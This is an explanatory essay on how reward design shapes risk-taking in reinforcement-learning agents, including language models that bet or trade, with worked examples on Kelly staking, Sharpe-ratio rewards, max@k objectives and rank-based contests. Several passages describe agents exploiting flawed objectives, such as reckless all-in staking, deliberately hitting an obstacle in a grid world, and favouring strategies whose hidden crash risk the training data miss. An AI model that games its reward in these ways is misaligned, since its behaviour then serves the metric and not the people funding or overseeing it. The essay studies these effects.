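Such a contest can push stakes in either direction, even when the reward is profit. If each rollout makes one even-money bet on the 60% coin, the larger stake finishes ahead 60% of the time, so training raises the stake until the agent recklessly bets its whole bankroll. If the bet is instead on the loaded die from earlier, which pays 5 to 1 and wins 20% of the time, the larger stake finishes behind 80% of the time. Training then lowers the stake to zero, even though the die earns the same average profit as the coin, 20 cents per dollar bet.

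GRPO preserves more information about the size of gains in larger groups, but it still limits the effect of a windfall. Suppose fifteen rollouts keep their starting money and one multiplies it by 100. The winner's advantage is 3.87, the same as for a gain of 1%. Under expected profit with β = 1, the advantage for the hundredfold win is 12.9. Rare large wins made Baumann's money-trained agent bold, so GRPO's division might make a profit-trained model somewhat more cautious than the reward alone would suggest.

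### What Avalon did with money

General Reasoning tested the trained model on an unreleased second version of KellyBench, with two tasks and five runs of each. Working alone, Avalon-M1-Mini lost 4.4% of its bankroll on average. Nemotron 3 Super, which another company trained from the same base model, lost 98.7% on average. Its ten runs together kept about 13% of one starting bankroll, so each run must have lost at least 87%.

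Avalon's result is far better, but an agent that placed no bets would have lost nothing. For an agent without an edge, the best stake is zero under all the rewards in the table. A loss of 4.4% could come from small stakes, from a few good runs that partly offset several bad ones, or from a mix of the two. *Avalon-M1* reports only averages, not ruin rates or the spread of results across runs. It also doesn't compare different values of β or compare GKPO with GRPO on the same betting tasks. General Reasoning has promised a separate report on the method.

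Without such a comparison, there is no good way to tell how much of Avalon's advantage came from GKPO. The two models differed in nearly all their later training, and Avalon had practised on a version of KellyBench built from earlier seasons. Avalon may have learned to build better forecasts, to follow the rules of the environment, or to bet less often.

The model can also work as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires others as specialists. It bet worse this way, and its average loss grew from 11.5% with up to two hires to 13.6% with up to four and 22.8% with up to eight. Another company's model, Inkling Small, did better as an organisation, losing 36.2% alone and 14.6% with eight hires. With only ten runs per setting, either pattern could be due to chance.

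Other parts of the training may also have affected Avalon's attitude to risk. In several environments where rewards could be positive or negative, General Reasoning excluded rollouts that earned exactly zero, to discourage inaction. *Avalon-M1* doesn't list these environments. If they included betting, the exclusion would help with the problem in Baumann's experiment, where some agents got stuck staking nothing. But placing no bets is the right choice when there is no edge, and the model could not learn directly that this was better than losing money, even when every other rollout in the group had lost.

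The agents showed some signs of caution. In a mixed-martial-arts betting environment late in training, an analyst agent tested a colleague's forecasting model on separate data and found that flat $1 bets would have lost 4.4% of the money staked. The earlier profits had appeared only on the data used to build the model. The chief executive then told the agent placing the bets to stop.

Avalon also became more cautious in a non-financial game. In a stag hunt, each of eight players chooses between a guaranteed reward and a larger one that requires six of them to cooperate. The share that chose cooperation fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward in their reasoning. But the risk in this game comes from other players' choices, and GKPO was only one part of the training, so this is weak evidence about how GKPO affects betting.

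### Rewarding the best of several attempts

GKPO's β can also go above 1. At β = 2, the agent values the square of its wealth, so it is risk seeking. As β rises further, the objective approaches the best result the agent could achieve. Jiang and colleagues used the formula to train risk-seeking models on mathematics problems. They applied it to the score itself, not to the logarithm of a bankroll, so in their work β = 0 is risk neutral and any positive β is risk seeking. General Reasoning also uses a positive β, but applies it to log wealth, so its agent is still risk averse about money.

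Jiang and colleagues wanted their models to keep exploring, because a model that already favours one way of solving a problem may keep refining it and never find a better one. In a test with 100 actions, they started agents near an action worth 0.6, when the best action was worth 1. Agents with β below 4 stayed near the first action, while those with β of 4 or more found the best. On six mathematics benchmarks, their method raised the chance that at least one of several answers was correct, without lowering the accuracy of single answers.

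Every action in the 100-action test had a fixed reward, so a high score showed that the agent had found something better. In a market, a high score may only reflect luck, and the training formula reinforces a lucky gamble just as strongly as a real improvement.

Other methods reward the best attempt directly. *RSPO* (2025) defines the max@k objective, the expected highest reward among k attempts. If an answer can only be right or wrong, this becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) is among the recent work on estimating the objective with less noise. Max@k makes sense in mathematics or programming, where a checker can pick out the correct answer and failed attempts do little harm. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) explains that rewarding the best of N attempts encourages rare, very good results even when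 this lowers the average, and tolerates N − 1 failures as long as one attempt succeeds.

Money is different because the failed accounts have lost real money. Suppose a bet wins 5% of the time and pays 15 to 1, so it loses 20 cents per dollar on average. An agent that stakes its whole bankroll ends with either 16 times its money or nothing. The chance of at least one win in 16 independent attempts is 56%, so the expected best result is about nine times the starting money. An agent rewarded for its best attempt would stake everything on this bet, although anyone who funded all 16 accounts would expect to lose a fifth of the total.

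Switching the reward to log wealth doesn't solve the problem. If training counts only the best of the 16 log results, the bet appears to win 56% of the time instead of 5%, and the stake that maximizes the reward is about 53% of the bankroll. The correct Kelly stake is zero because the bet has no edge.

A simple version of max@k has another fault, which *RSPO* calls hitchhiking. If every attempt in a group receives the group's highest reward, training also reinforces poor attempts that shared a group with a good one. For a trading agent, training could reinforce decisions that led to bankruptcy because another rollout made a large profit. *RSPO* and related methods assign credit more accurately by separating the contributions of individual attempts, but the objective still ignores how much the attempts other than the best one lost.

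*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same advantage as GKPO at β = 1 to problems with right and wrong answers, where it is equivalent to training on a weighted mix of pass@k objectives for different values of k. The method did better on pass@16 than training on pass@k directly, and better on single answers than ordinary training on average reward. These results, like those of Baumann's money-trained agent, show that training directly on a measure doesn't guarantee the best score on it.

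### When the reward leaves out the money

The best way to isolate GKPO's effect would be to train one language model several times, changing only the financial reward. No one appears to have published such an experiment, but similar comparisons exist for other kinds of trading agents. In *AllocFlow*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to divide money among cryptocurrency futures, using group-based training with eight candidate portfolios at a time. When they rewarded total return, the model earned 60.6% a year after fees, and its largest fall from a peak was about 17%. When they rewarded return relative to volatility, it earned 51.4%, and its largest fall was about 13%.

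Wang and colleagues scaled all candidate portfolios to the same total size before scoring them, so training could not directly reward a larger position. The extra risk under the return reward must therefore have come mainly from the combination of positions the model chose. Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) also changed only the reward when they trained agents on British share-index data. On other indices, the agents with profit-based rewards traded more aggressively and had more variable results.

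Language models for trading often learn from a reward that leaves out part of the financial result. *Trading-R1* (2025) trained a model to choose among five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy, and rewarded it according to how the share then performed relative to the market. The reward levels off for large price moves and has an upper and a lower limit. This prevents one extreme event from dominating training, as GKPO's floor does, but once the reward reaches its lower limit, a worse crash does not reduce it further.

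In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) used a reward that ignored the size of the price move. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether the Bitcoin market would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. The model learned first from labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a correct prediction earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with an additional reward for following the required format. It predicted much more accurately than the same model without this training, but earned a lower cumulative return in a simulated trading test.

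Jang and colleagues attribute this to a reward that ignored risk and the size of price movements. For example, a trader who gains 1% on nine days out of ten and loses 15% on the tenth ends about 7% down. One who gains 6% on four days and loses 2% on the other six ends about 12% up. Yet the first trader would earn a much higher reward for correct predictions, having been right on nine days instead of four.

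Training never presented the model in *The Losing Winner* with a gamble over money, so the model was not risk seeking in the usual sense. Its reward did not distinguish mistakes that would lose little money from ruinous ones, so any risk it took in the trading test was a side effect of its predictions and the rule that turned them into trades. The experiment covers one small model and one asset. Its baseline had neither reinforcement learning nor training on labelled examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

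A reward can encourage better probabilities as well as correct predictions. One common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize overconfidence, and reports that adding the Brier score improved both accuracy and calibration. It also notes that nobody had yet tested whether the skill of one model, trained on tens of thousands of questions drawn from news, carried over to trading with real money.

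*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) came closer by using a model's forecasts to place hypothetical bets on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. None of the models tested had a better Brier score than the market, but the researchers judged the forecasts accurate enough to add useful information to the market's prices. Every bet was for one share, so the test measured the model's ability to choose bets but not to size them.

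Forecast errors cost more when the forecast also sets the size of the bet. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) compared several staking rules on language models' forecasts, including equal bets and the Kelly stake. It warns that Kelly can make individual positions much too large when the estimated edge is wrong, as happened to the agent that mistook a 60% coin for a 70% one.

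## Trading agents rewarded for return minus volatility

Developers who worry that a trading agent will be reckless usually reward it less when its returns are volatile. Some subtract a volatility penalty from the return. Others reward the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, lists both profit and the Sharpe ratio among typical rewards for reinforcement learning in finance.

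A simple variance penalty can work well. On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an agent that stakes a share f of its bankroll has an average return of 0.2f per flip and a variance of 0.96f². If the reward is the average return minus β times the variance, the best stake is about 0.104/β. Setting β to 0.5 gives a stake of 20.8%, close to the Kelly stake of 20%, and setting it to 1 gives about half Kelly. Sato (2019), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Financial Portfolios*, explains that the match occurs because, when returns are small, the change in log wealth is roughly the return minus half its square.

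The match fails when gains are large and rare. Suppose someone offers the agent a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of tripling its bankroll. The average return is 2% and the variance is about 4%, so at β = 1 the ticket has a negative reward and the agent turns it down, although any agent that preferred more money to less would accept it.

The Sharpe ratio can help an agent choose between bets, but not decide how much to stake. In the coin bet, the average return and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the stake, so the ratio is about 0.20 per flip whether the agent stakes 1% or 90%.

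Results have depended heavily on the choice of reward. Sato describes a cryptocurrency trading agent that was rewarded for average log returns, with no volatility penalty, and often moved nearly all its money in and out of a few assets. In another study Sato reviews, an agent trading two stocks achieved a higher Sharpe ratio when it was rewarded for return minus a volatility penalty than when it was rewarded for the Sharpe ratio minus the same kind of penalty.

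### The differential Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio describes a whole series of returns, but an agent that learns as it trades needs a reward after each period. In the late 1990s, Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used a reward that estimates how much the latest return changes the ratio. The agent keeps a running average A of its returns and a running average B of their squares. When a new return R arrives, the differential Sharpe ratio is

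[B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)] / (B − A²)^1.5.

Afterwards, A moves a small step toward R, and B moves a small step toward R². The first part of the formula rewards returns above the running average. When A is positive, the second part penalizes unusually large gains and losses.

Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, points out that this reward penalizes very large gains. The reward peaks at a return of R = B/A and falls beyond that. For a trader whose monthly returns have averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 1%, the peak is at a 2% return, and a 5% gain earns the same reward as a 1% loss.

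Under this formula, the agent's attitude to risk also depends on its record. The reward curves downward in R when A is positive, which makes the agent risk averse from one period to the next. It is linear when A is zero and curves upward when A is negative, so an agent with a losing record becomes risk seeking. This happens because a negative average divided by a larger standard deviation is closer to zero.

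Moody and Saffell trained trading agents to switch between US shares and Treasury bills (short-term government debt). They retrained them every year on the previous 20 years of data and tested them on the years 1970 to 1994. Trading by majority vote, 30 agents achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding shares throughout. The agents bet against shares during the falls of 1974 and 1987 but stayed invested during the 1991 fall.

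This comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from the traders' skill at forecasting. The traders also took positions of a fixed size, so the reward could influence when they held shares but not how much they invested. *Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios* (1998) gives more direct evidence because it compared rewards, and found that training on the differential Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than training on profit.

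Saffell then replaced volatility with downside deviation, the square root of the average squared loss, which ignores the size of gains. In simulations with artificial prices, traders trained this way had worst falls from a peak about half as large as those of traders trained on the Sharpe ratio. In one test period, the downside-trained trader stayed out of the market while the Sharpe-trained trader took its worst losses. As the Sharpe-trained trader recovered from a severe loss, its volatility penalty kept rising because the Sharpe ratio counted the rebound as risk.

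Developers still use the original reward. *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) describes recent work that chooses portfolio weights to maximize it.

### Heading straight for the obstacle

A volatility penalty also needs a definition of what counts as a deviation. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, start from an earlier objective that compares the reward at every step with one common target, the average reward per step. An agent can reduce this penalty by making its results more certain or by spreading them more evenly over time. Their own time-varying version gives each step a separate target, the average reward at that step among episodes still running. The agent then maximizes

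expected total reward − β × expected sum of (reward at step i − target for step i)².

An uneven plan no longer costs anything as long as its results are predictable.

Cacciamani and colleagues at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo tested both versions on the task of selling a million shares within five days. In their model, selling everything at once lowers the price received by $2.50 a share, compared with 50 cents for equal daily sales, but avoids the risk that the price will fall in the meantime. Under the common target, even extremely risk-averse agents never sold everything at once, because that would have put the whole cost on the first day. Under the time-varying targets, a risk-neutral agent sold equal amounts each day and an extremely risk-averse one sold everything immediately.

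The time-varying objective had stranger effects in a grid world, a board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent gains 35 points for reaching the goal, loses 35 for hitting an obstacle and loses one for any other step. Episodes last at most 35 steps, and 8% of the time a random move replaces the agent's choice. The quickest route takes four steps and passes through a narrow corridor near the obstacles, so one might expect a cautious agent to take a longer route.

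Strongly averse agents instead headed straight for an obstacle. The objective penalizes only deviations from the expected reward, so a guaranteed loss of 35 points adds nothing to the penalty. Random moves make the loss slightly uncertain, but it is still much more predictable than the result of trying to reach the goal. The agents could also have wandered far from the obstacles, but Cacciamani and colleagues point out that wandering for 35 steps would lose 35 points anyway, and bad luck could make the total worse.

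The dive therefore depends on the time limit as well as the penalty. If episodes ended after ten steps, an agent would lose only ten points by avoiding the obstacles and would have much less reason to hit one.

Moderately risk-averse agents still took the risky corridor, but they stopped just short of the goal, made two unnecessary moves and entered the goal on the sixth step. They waited because each step has a separate target. Random moves delay some episodes, so an agent that always tried to finish on step four would receive 35 points on that step in most episodes and −1 in the others. If a quarter of episodes were late, the variance of that step's reward would be about 243, while waiting two steps loses only two points. By step six, the agent can reach the goal in nearly every episode, which makes the reward more predictable.

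The same mechanism may explain why these agents didn't take a longer route. With more steps, random moves have more chances to change the arrival time, and the objective penalizes that uncertainty even if the agent reaches the goal safely.

Cacciamani and colleagues calculated the best policies exactly, so poor training can't explain these results. When they penalized large gains less heavily, some fairly risk-averse agents took a longer, safer route to the goal, but unnecessary moves remained. An exponential formula, under which a larger gain is always better, removed only some of these moves. A neural network trained on the objective had difficulty finding the small improvements that such moves offer. Imperfect learning may therefore produce more sensible behaviour than optimizing the objective exactly.

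Cacciamani and colleagues expect few problems of this kind in finance, where large gains at unpredictable times are uncommon. Their expectation is reasonable for selling a block of shares, but less so for a bet that pays out all at once on an uncertain date.

### Steady gains and a rare crash

A reward based on volatility can also favour a strategy whose losses are too rare to appear in the record. Suppose a strategy gains 1% a month with probability 0.99 and loses 90% otherwise. Its average return is 0.09% a month. The chance of five years without a loss is 0.99^60, or about 55%. Every month in such a record shows the same 1% gain, so the standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite. The strategy's true annualised Sharpe ratio is about 0.03.

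The average monthly change in log wealth is

0.99 × log(1.01) + 0.01 × log(0.1) = −0.013.

An account that keeps using the strategy therefore shrinks by about 1.3% a month in the long run. Recovering from a single loss takes 19 years of uninterrupted gains. For an account that starts with $100, the results are:

| Years | Chance of no loss | Expected account | Median account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | $106 | $182 |
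| 10 | 30% | $111 | $33 |
| 20 | 9% | $124 | $11 |

After five years, even the median account looks excellent. The Sharpe ratio is the same whether an agent puts 10% or 100% of its money into this strategy, but an agent that knew the true odds and maximized log wealth would put in only 10%. Maximizing log wealth doesn't protect an agent if its training data contain no crash, because the strategy then appears to make money with no risk of loss, and any reward that increases with wealth will favor it.

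Traders can produce returns like these by selling options. The seller of a put option, for example, collects a fee and must pay out if a share falls below an agreed price. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how a fund manager with no forecasting skill could use options to maximize the Sharpe ratio. This strategy gives up the largest gains and accepts large losses in a crash in return for steady income at other times.

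In one of their examples, a share index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 over a year. Adding two kinds of option raises this to 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.75. If the manager is judged on monthly returns instead, the greatest possible improvement is only 1.4%. However, these figures use the true probabilities, and a short record with no crash in it can make the strategy look far better.

Goetzmann and colleagues give the example of a hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Its manager reportedly told the Art Institute of Chicago that the fund could guarantee profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and would lose money only if the underlying shares fell by more than 30%. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

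The Sharpe ratio can understate real skill. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always knew which companies in each industry would do best. A fund that followed them would have gained at least 46% in every year from 1981 to 1999, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26 because its gains were larger in some years than in others.

A manager can also game the ratio by changing how much risk they take partway through. If the average return so far is below the interest rate, the manager maximizes the final ratio by borrowing heavily and betting as much as possible. After a good start, the manager should aim for returns similar to those already earned. The differential Sharpe ratio creates a similar incentive when its running average is negative, so a reward intended to limit risk can encourage an agent to gamble after losses.

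Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when trading is expensive. They also described a measure that nobody can manipulate under certain conditions. It resembles the average of a power utility function over the history of returns. Power utility functions include the square root of wealth and, as a limiting case, its logarithm. A lucky record would still score well on this measure. But with log wealth, the strategy above has an expected score of −1.3% a month, so an agent couldn't expect to improve its score by adopting it.

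### Combining several measures

Some developers hope that a combination of measures will be harder to game than any one of them. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, proposed a reward that adds three terms and subtracts a fourth, each multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses:

- annual return
- return above a benchmark, divided by beta
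- annual return above the interest rate, divided by beta (the Treynor ratio)
- downside deviation, which the reward subtracts

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. Srivastava and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of weights and compared their results on historical data. They write that the weights made agents more conservative or more aggressive, but they don't give results for each combination.

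The weights are difficult to interpret as an attitude to risk, partly because the terms are in different units. With equal weights, a portfolio that returns 20% a year with a daily downside deviation of 1% gains 0.20 from the return term and loses 0.01 to the penalty, so the penalty has little effect. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that developers may rescale the terms, but the choice of scale then also affects how cautious the agent is.

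Dividing by beta creates another problem, because the Treynor ratio can become very large when beta is close to zero. A return seven percentage points above the interest rate adds 0.07 to the ratio when beta is 1, but 7 when beta is 0.01. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays safely above zero, but their agents could bet on falling prices or hold no shares, and either choice can push beta to zero or below.

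The combination doesn't detect the hidden loss either, because all four terms are calculated from the same record, which can't show a loss that hasn't happened yet. In a record without a crash, the strategy returns 12.7% a year and has no downside deviation. Its returns never change, so its beta is zero and the other two terms involve division by zero.

Srivastava and colleagues tested their reward with PPO, the algorithm from the coin-toss experiment, on several individual stocks and a portfolio of five technology companies. On NVIDIA shares, their agent's gain peaked at 42%, and its largest fall from a peak was 8%. Competing strategies from a trading platform had peak gains of up to 38% and fell by as much as 15%. On Costco shares, the agent's gain peaked at 22%, compared with 20% for the competing strategies.

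Srivastava and colleagues changed the whole trading system in these comparisons, so the results can't show whether the composite reward helped. They also don't state which periods they used for training and which for testing. To isolate the reward's effect, they would need to train otherwise identical agents on the composite reward and on each of its terms separately, then test them on new data that include a crash.

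## Fund managers and forecasters judged by rank

All the rewards in the previous section are calculated from an agent's own returns. Under a tournament incentive, pay or praise depends on how those returns rank against competitors', so the best gamble also depends on what competitors do. Most research on such incentives concerns people, especially fund managers and forecasters.

Suppose 100 investors compete for one prize, and 99 of them earn a safe 5%. The other investor takes a gamble with a 10% chance of gaining 60% and a 90% chance of losing 10%. The gamble returns −3% on average, but it gives the investor a 10% chance of winning the prize. Taking the safe 5% would put the investor in a hundred-way tie, with a 1% chance of winning.

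The other 99 investors have the same reason to gamble. If they all do, each is back to a 1% chance of winning, and the average return falls from 5% to −3%. No investor gains by being the only one to switch back to the safe investment, because they would win only if all 99 gambles failed, which happens about once in 34,000 contests.

To beat 99 safe investors, though, the winner only has to finish slightly above 5%, so a longshot isn't the best strategy. A gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 6% and a 10% chance of losing everything returns −4.6% on average, but it takes first place 90% of the time. Judging by rank can therefore favour either longshots or steady gains with a rare crash, depending on how high the competitors are likely to finish.

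If the organizer instead gives no prize and punishes whoever comes last, an investor who takes the original gamble comes last 90% of the time, so the safe option is better. This contest can also make people too cautious. A gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 20% and a 10% chance of losing 10% returns 17% on average, but an investor who takes it alone comes last 10% of the time instead of 1%. Each investor therefore has a reason to refuse it, even though everyone would be richer on average if they all took it.

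*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives a general rule that contestants should prefer a riskier performance when fewer than half of them win, and a safer one when more than half do. If the prize is fixed and contestants care only about winning it, their own taste for risk doesn't matter, because anyone who prefers the prize to nothing wants the highest chance of getting it.

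### What contest theory predicts

In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), Hvide modelled workers who choose how hard to work and how much risk to take. The workers dislike effort but lose nothing directly by taking more risk. In the only equilibrium, a set of choices where no worker gains by changing only their own, they take excessive risks and make little effort. Added risk makes effort less worthwhile. If two workers' results vary independently along a bell curve, doubling the spread of both halves the chance that a little extra effort changes who wins. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the worker with the "most moderate" output, which can sustain high effort and low risk.

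*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about contests with a single prize. In its model, contestants also choose both effort and risk, but giving the whole prize budget to the winner produces the most effort under a wide variety of costs. The paper compares this only with other ways of dividing a budget among ranks, not with paying people for their absolute results. An organizer who wants effort may accept the added risk, but might not if the contestants are investing the organizer's money.

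Risk is the only choice in the contest that Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, analysed. Each of n players starts with the same balance and privately watches it fluctuate at random, much as in an online casino tournament. Players may stop whenever they like but must stop at zero, and the highest final balance wins. If the game is fair, a player in equilibrium is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so the chance of winning must rise in a straight line with the balance. That chance is 1/n at the starting balance, which makes it x/n at x times the starting balance. Since a player wins only if all n − 1 rivals finish lower, each rival must finish below x with probability

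(x / n)^(1/(n − 1)),

for any x up to n. The formula gives these results:

| Players | Highest possible balance | Median balance | Chance of losing over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the start | Same as the start | 5% |
| 10 | 10 times the start | 2% of the start | 60% |
| 100 | 100 times the start | Almost nothing | 93% |

The average final balance equals the starting balance in every row, but with a hundred players, most of the money ends up with a few of them.

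Players keep gambling even when the game loses money on average. If all rivals stopped immediately, a player could keep gambling until slightly ahead, which is enough to win, or broke, and getting slightly ahead is much more likely. Seel and Strack found that average losses are greatest when the game is only slightly unfavourable, because players then gamble for longer. For two players, their formula gives a maximum average loss of about 8.6% of the starting balance. Paying each player in proportion to the final balance would remove the incentive to play a losing game.

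### Competing with a Kelly bettor

The Kelly stake can still be useful in a contest. In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980), Robert Bell and Thomas Cover considered two investors with equal money who each want to finish ahead of the other. A plain Kelly bettor does badly if this contest lasts for one flip of the 60% coin, because a rival who stakes 21% instead of 20% finishes ahead whenever the coin lands heads.

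Bell and Cover added a step before the bet. The Kelly bettor exchanges each dollar for a random amount between $0 and $2, with every amount equally likely. The exchange is fair because the average is $1. No single rival can then finish with more money than the Kelly bettor more than half the time, however the rival bets and even if the rival makes a fair exchange too.

To see why, let U be the random amount, S the rival's final wealth, and S* the wealth the Kelly bettor would have had without the exchange. The rival wins when U is no greater than S/S*. Since U is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of this is at most half of S/S*. The average of S/S* is never above 1 when S* comes from Kelly betting, so the rival's chance of winning is at most one half. On the 60% coin, a rival who stakes a share f gives an average of

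0.6 × (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f)/0.8 = 1,

whatever f is.

Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, extended the result to many rounds of investing and to any goal that increases with the ratio of one investor's wealth to the other's. Garivaltis (2019), in *A Note on Universal Bilinear Portfolios*, points out that this result holds even for a single period, unlike Kelly's long-run argument.

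The exchange has a 25% chance of losing more than half of the bankroll. It also lowers expected log wealth by 0.31, which takes about 15 flips at the Kelly stake to earn back. Someone maximizing log wealth with no rival to beat would refuse the exchange.

### Rivals, prizes and deadlines

The same exchange fails against many rivals. If 99 contestants used it, none would have more than $2 for each original dollar, and the hundredth could go double or nothing and come first half the time. Replacing the even spread with Seel and Strack's distribution for 100 players repairs the proof. If 99 contestants use that distribution and then bet the Kelly stake, the hundredth cannot win more than 1% of the time. But 93% of those 99 contestants will have lost over 90% of their money before they place a bet.

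More prizes can make gambling less attractive. In the opening example, an investor who plays safe alongside the other 99 has a 1% chance of winning for each prize on offer. A gambler's chance stays at 10%, so gambling improves the investor's odds only if there are fewer than ten prizes.

How much risk a contestant should take also depends on their position. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, advise maximizing variability from a weak position and minimizing it from a strong one, though contestants in the middle sometimes do best with an intermediate level. In Bell and Cover's game, an investor with half as much money as the rival should accept a 50% chance of immediate ruin for a chance to catch up, and even then wins only a quarter of the time. Seel and Strack's trailing player likewise gambles until the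 balance reaches either zero or the leader's starting point.

How much risk a trailing agent needs to take depends on the time left. Suppose an agent has $80 and can bet on the 60% coin, while its rival holds $100 in cash. With one flip left, the Kelly stake would bring the agent to $96 at best, so it must stake more than a quarter of its money to have any chance of finishing ahead, and that chance is then 60%. With 100 flips left, the agent can bet the Kelly stake throughout and finish ahead about 82% of the time.

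### Mutual funds behind at mid-year

Mutual fund managers compete in a kind of annual tournament, because new investments tend to go to the fund with the highest relative performance in a calendar year (*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, 2024). Moving up a few places near the top of the rankings attracts much more money than the same move lower down, and a larger fund earns more in fees. A manager who is behind in June therefore has a reason to take more risk before December.

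In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) compared the volatility of 334 growth-oriented funds' returns before and after the middle of the year, using data from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were ahead. According to the magazine strategy+business, the effect was present throughout a 12-year period but was much stronger in the last few years, when the media paid more attention to relative performance.

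A fund can become more volatile without its manager choosing to take more risk. Shares generally become more volatile after they fall, partly because of debt, as Karoui and Meier (2015) note in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*. If a company has $100 of assets and $50 of debt, a 1% change in the value of its assets changes the value of its shares by 2%. If the assets fall to $90, the same 1% change moves the shares by 2.25%. A fund that owned these shares would have a bad first half and a more volatile second half even if its manager did nothing. Karoui and Meier therefore used the funds' holdings to separate deliberate changes in risk from changes in the market.

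Later research also found periods when leading funds, rather than trailing ones, increased risk. This can be sensible if the leader expects the trailing fund to gamble, because buying the same risky shares preserves its lead whether they rise or fall. Fear of losing their jobs also affects how much risk managers take. The University of Gothenburg's *Tournament incentives and the risk-taking behavior of financial agents* notes that managers at the bottom of the rankings risk dismissal. A manager just above that group has a reason to play safe, while one already in it may gamble to escape.

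### Rankings in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether a ranking changes behaviour when no money depends on it. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, gave investment decisions to 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were underperforming took more risk when they saw a ranking, even without prizes for rank. The students took more risk only when their pay depended on rank.

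In their 2016 draft of the paper, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel studied 204 professionals and attributed the effect to their desire for a positive self-image. The rankings were anonymous, so the professionals couldn't have been trying to impress colleagues, and paying them for rank didn't increase their risk-taking further. A leaderboard may therefore change how much someone risks even if rank isn't part of the official reward.

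*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) tested Seel and Strack's predictions in a laboratory with 240 students. Each student watched a balance that started at 15 and rose or fell by 1 four times a second, and chose when to stop. In each pair, the student who stopped at the higher balance won €1.50. The chance of an upward move was 49.6%, 47% or 34%, depending on the group. As the theory predicts, losses were greatest in the 47% group, where students stopped at 12.9 on average, compared with 14.7 in each of the other two groups.

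When the same students played without a rival, their chance of winning the prize was their final balance divided by 30, so the best choice was to stop immediately. In the 47% group, students still chose to keep playing in 79% of decisions, compared with 82% in the contest, and finished with an average balance of 12.7. Most of the gambling that looked like a response to competition also happened without it. To judge how rank affects language models that trade in public contests, researchers would need the same kind of comparison.

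Embrey and colleagues also point out that taking more risk raised the expected return in Kirchler's experiments but not in their own. The underperforming professionals were therefore not necessarily making a mistake. In another experiment that Embrey and colleagues describe, students who were behind bought assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead bought assets with a small chance of a large loss. These are roughly the right choices for catching up and for protecting a lead.

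### Why forecasters exaggerate

Judging forecasters by rank can distort the probabilities they state, much as stakes can. Many forecasting contests use the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Forecasters get the highest average score by reporting their honest probabilities, but they can often improve their chance of coming first by reporting something else.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. Reporting 91% instead raises the forecaster's chance of winning to 80% and lowers their expected score by only 0.012.

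Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Landgraf modeled both the games and what competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, showed that honesty may not be the best strategy for a forecaster who is far better than the rest, however many events the contest includes. Many people had assumed that it would be, given enough events. Suppose this forecaster correctly gives the favourite a 90% chance in each of nine games, while everyone else says 50%. Honest forecasts win the contest if at least seven favourites win, which happens 95% of the time. If the forecaster says 70% instead, six are enough, and the chance of winning rises to 99%.

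A strong forecaster can protect a lead by moving closer to the crowd's forecast, while weaker ones exaggerate theirs in the hope of a lucky score. But Monroe and colleagues found that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about each other's skill and about the outcomes.

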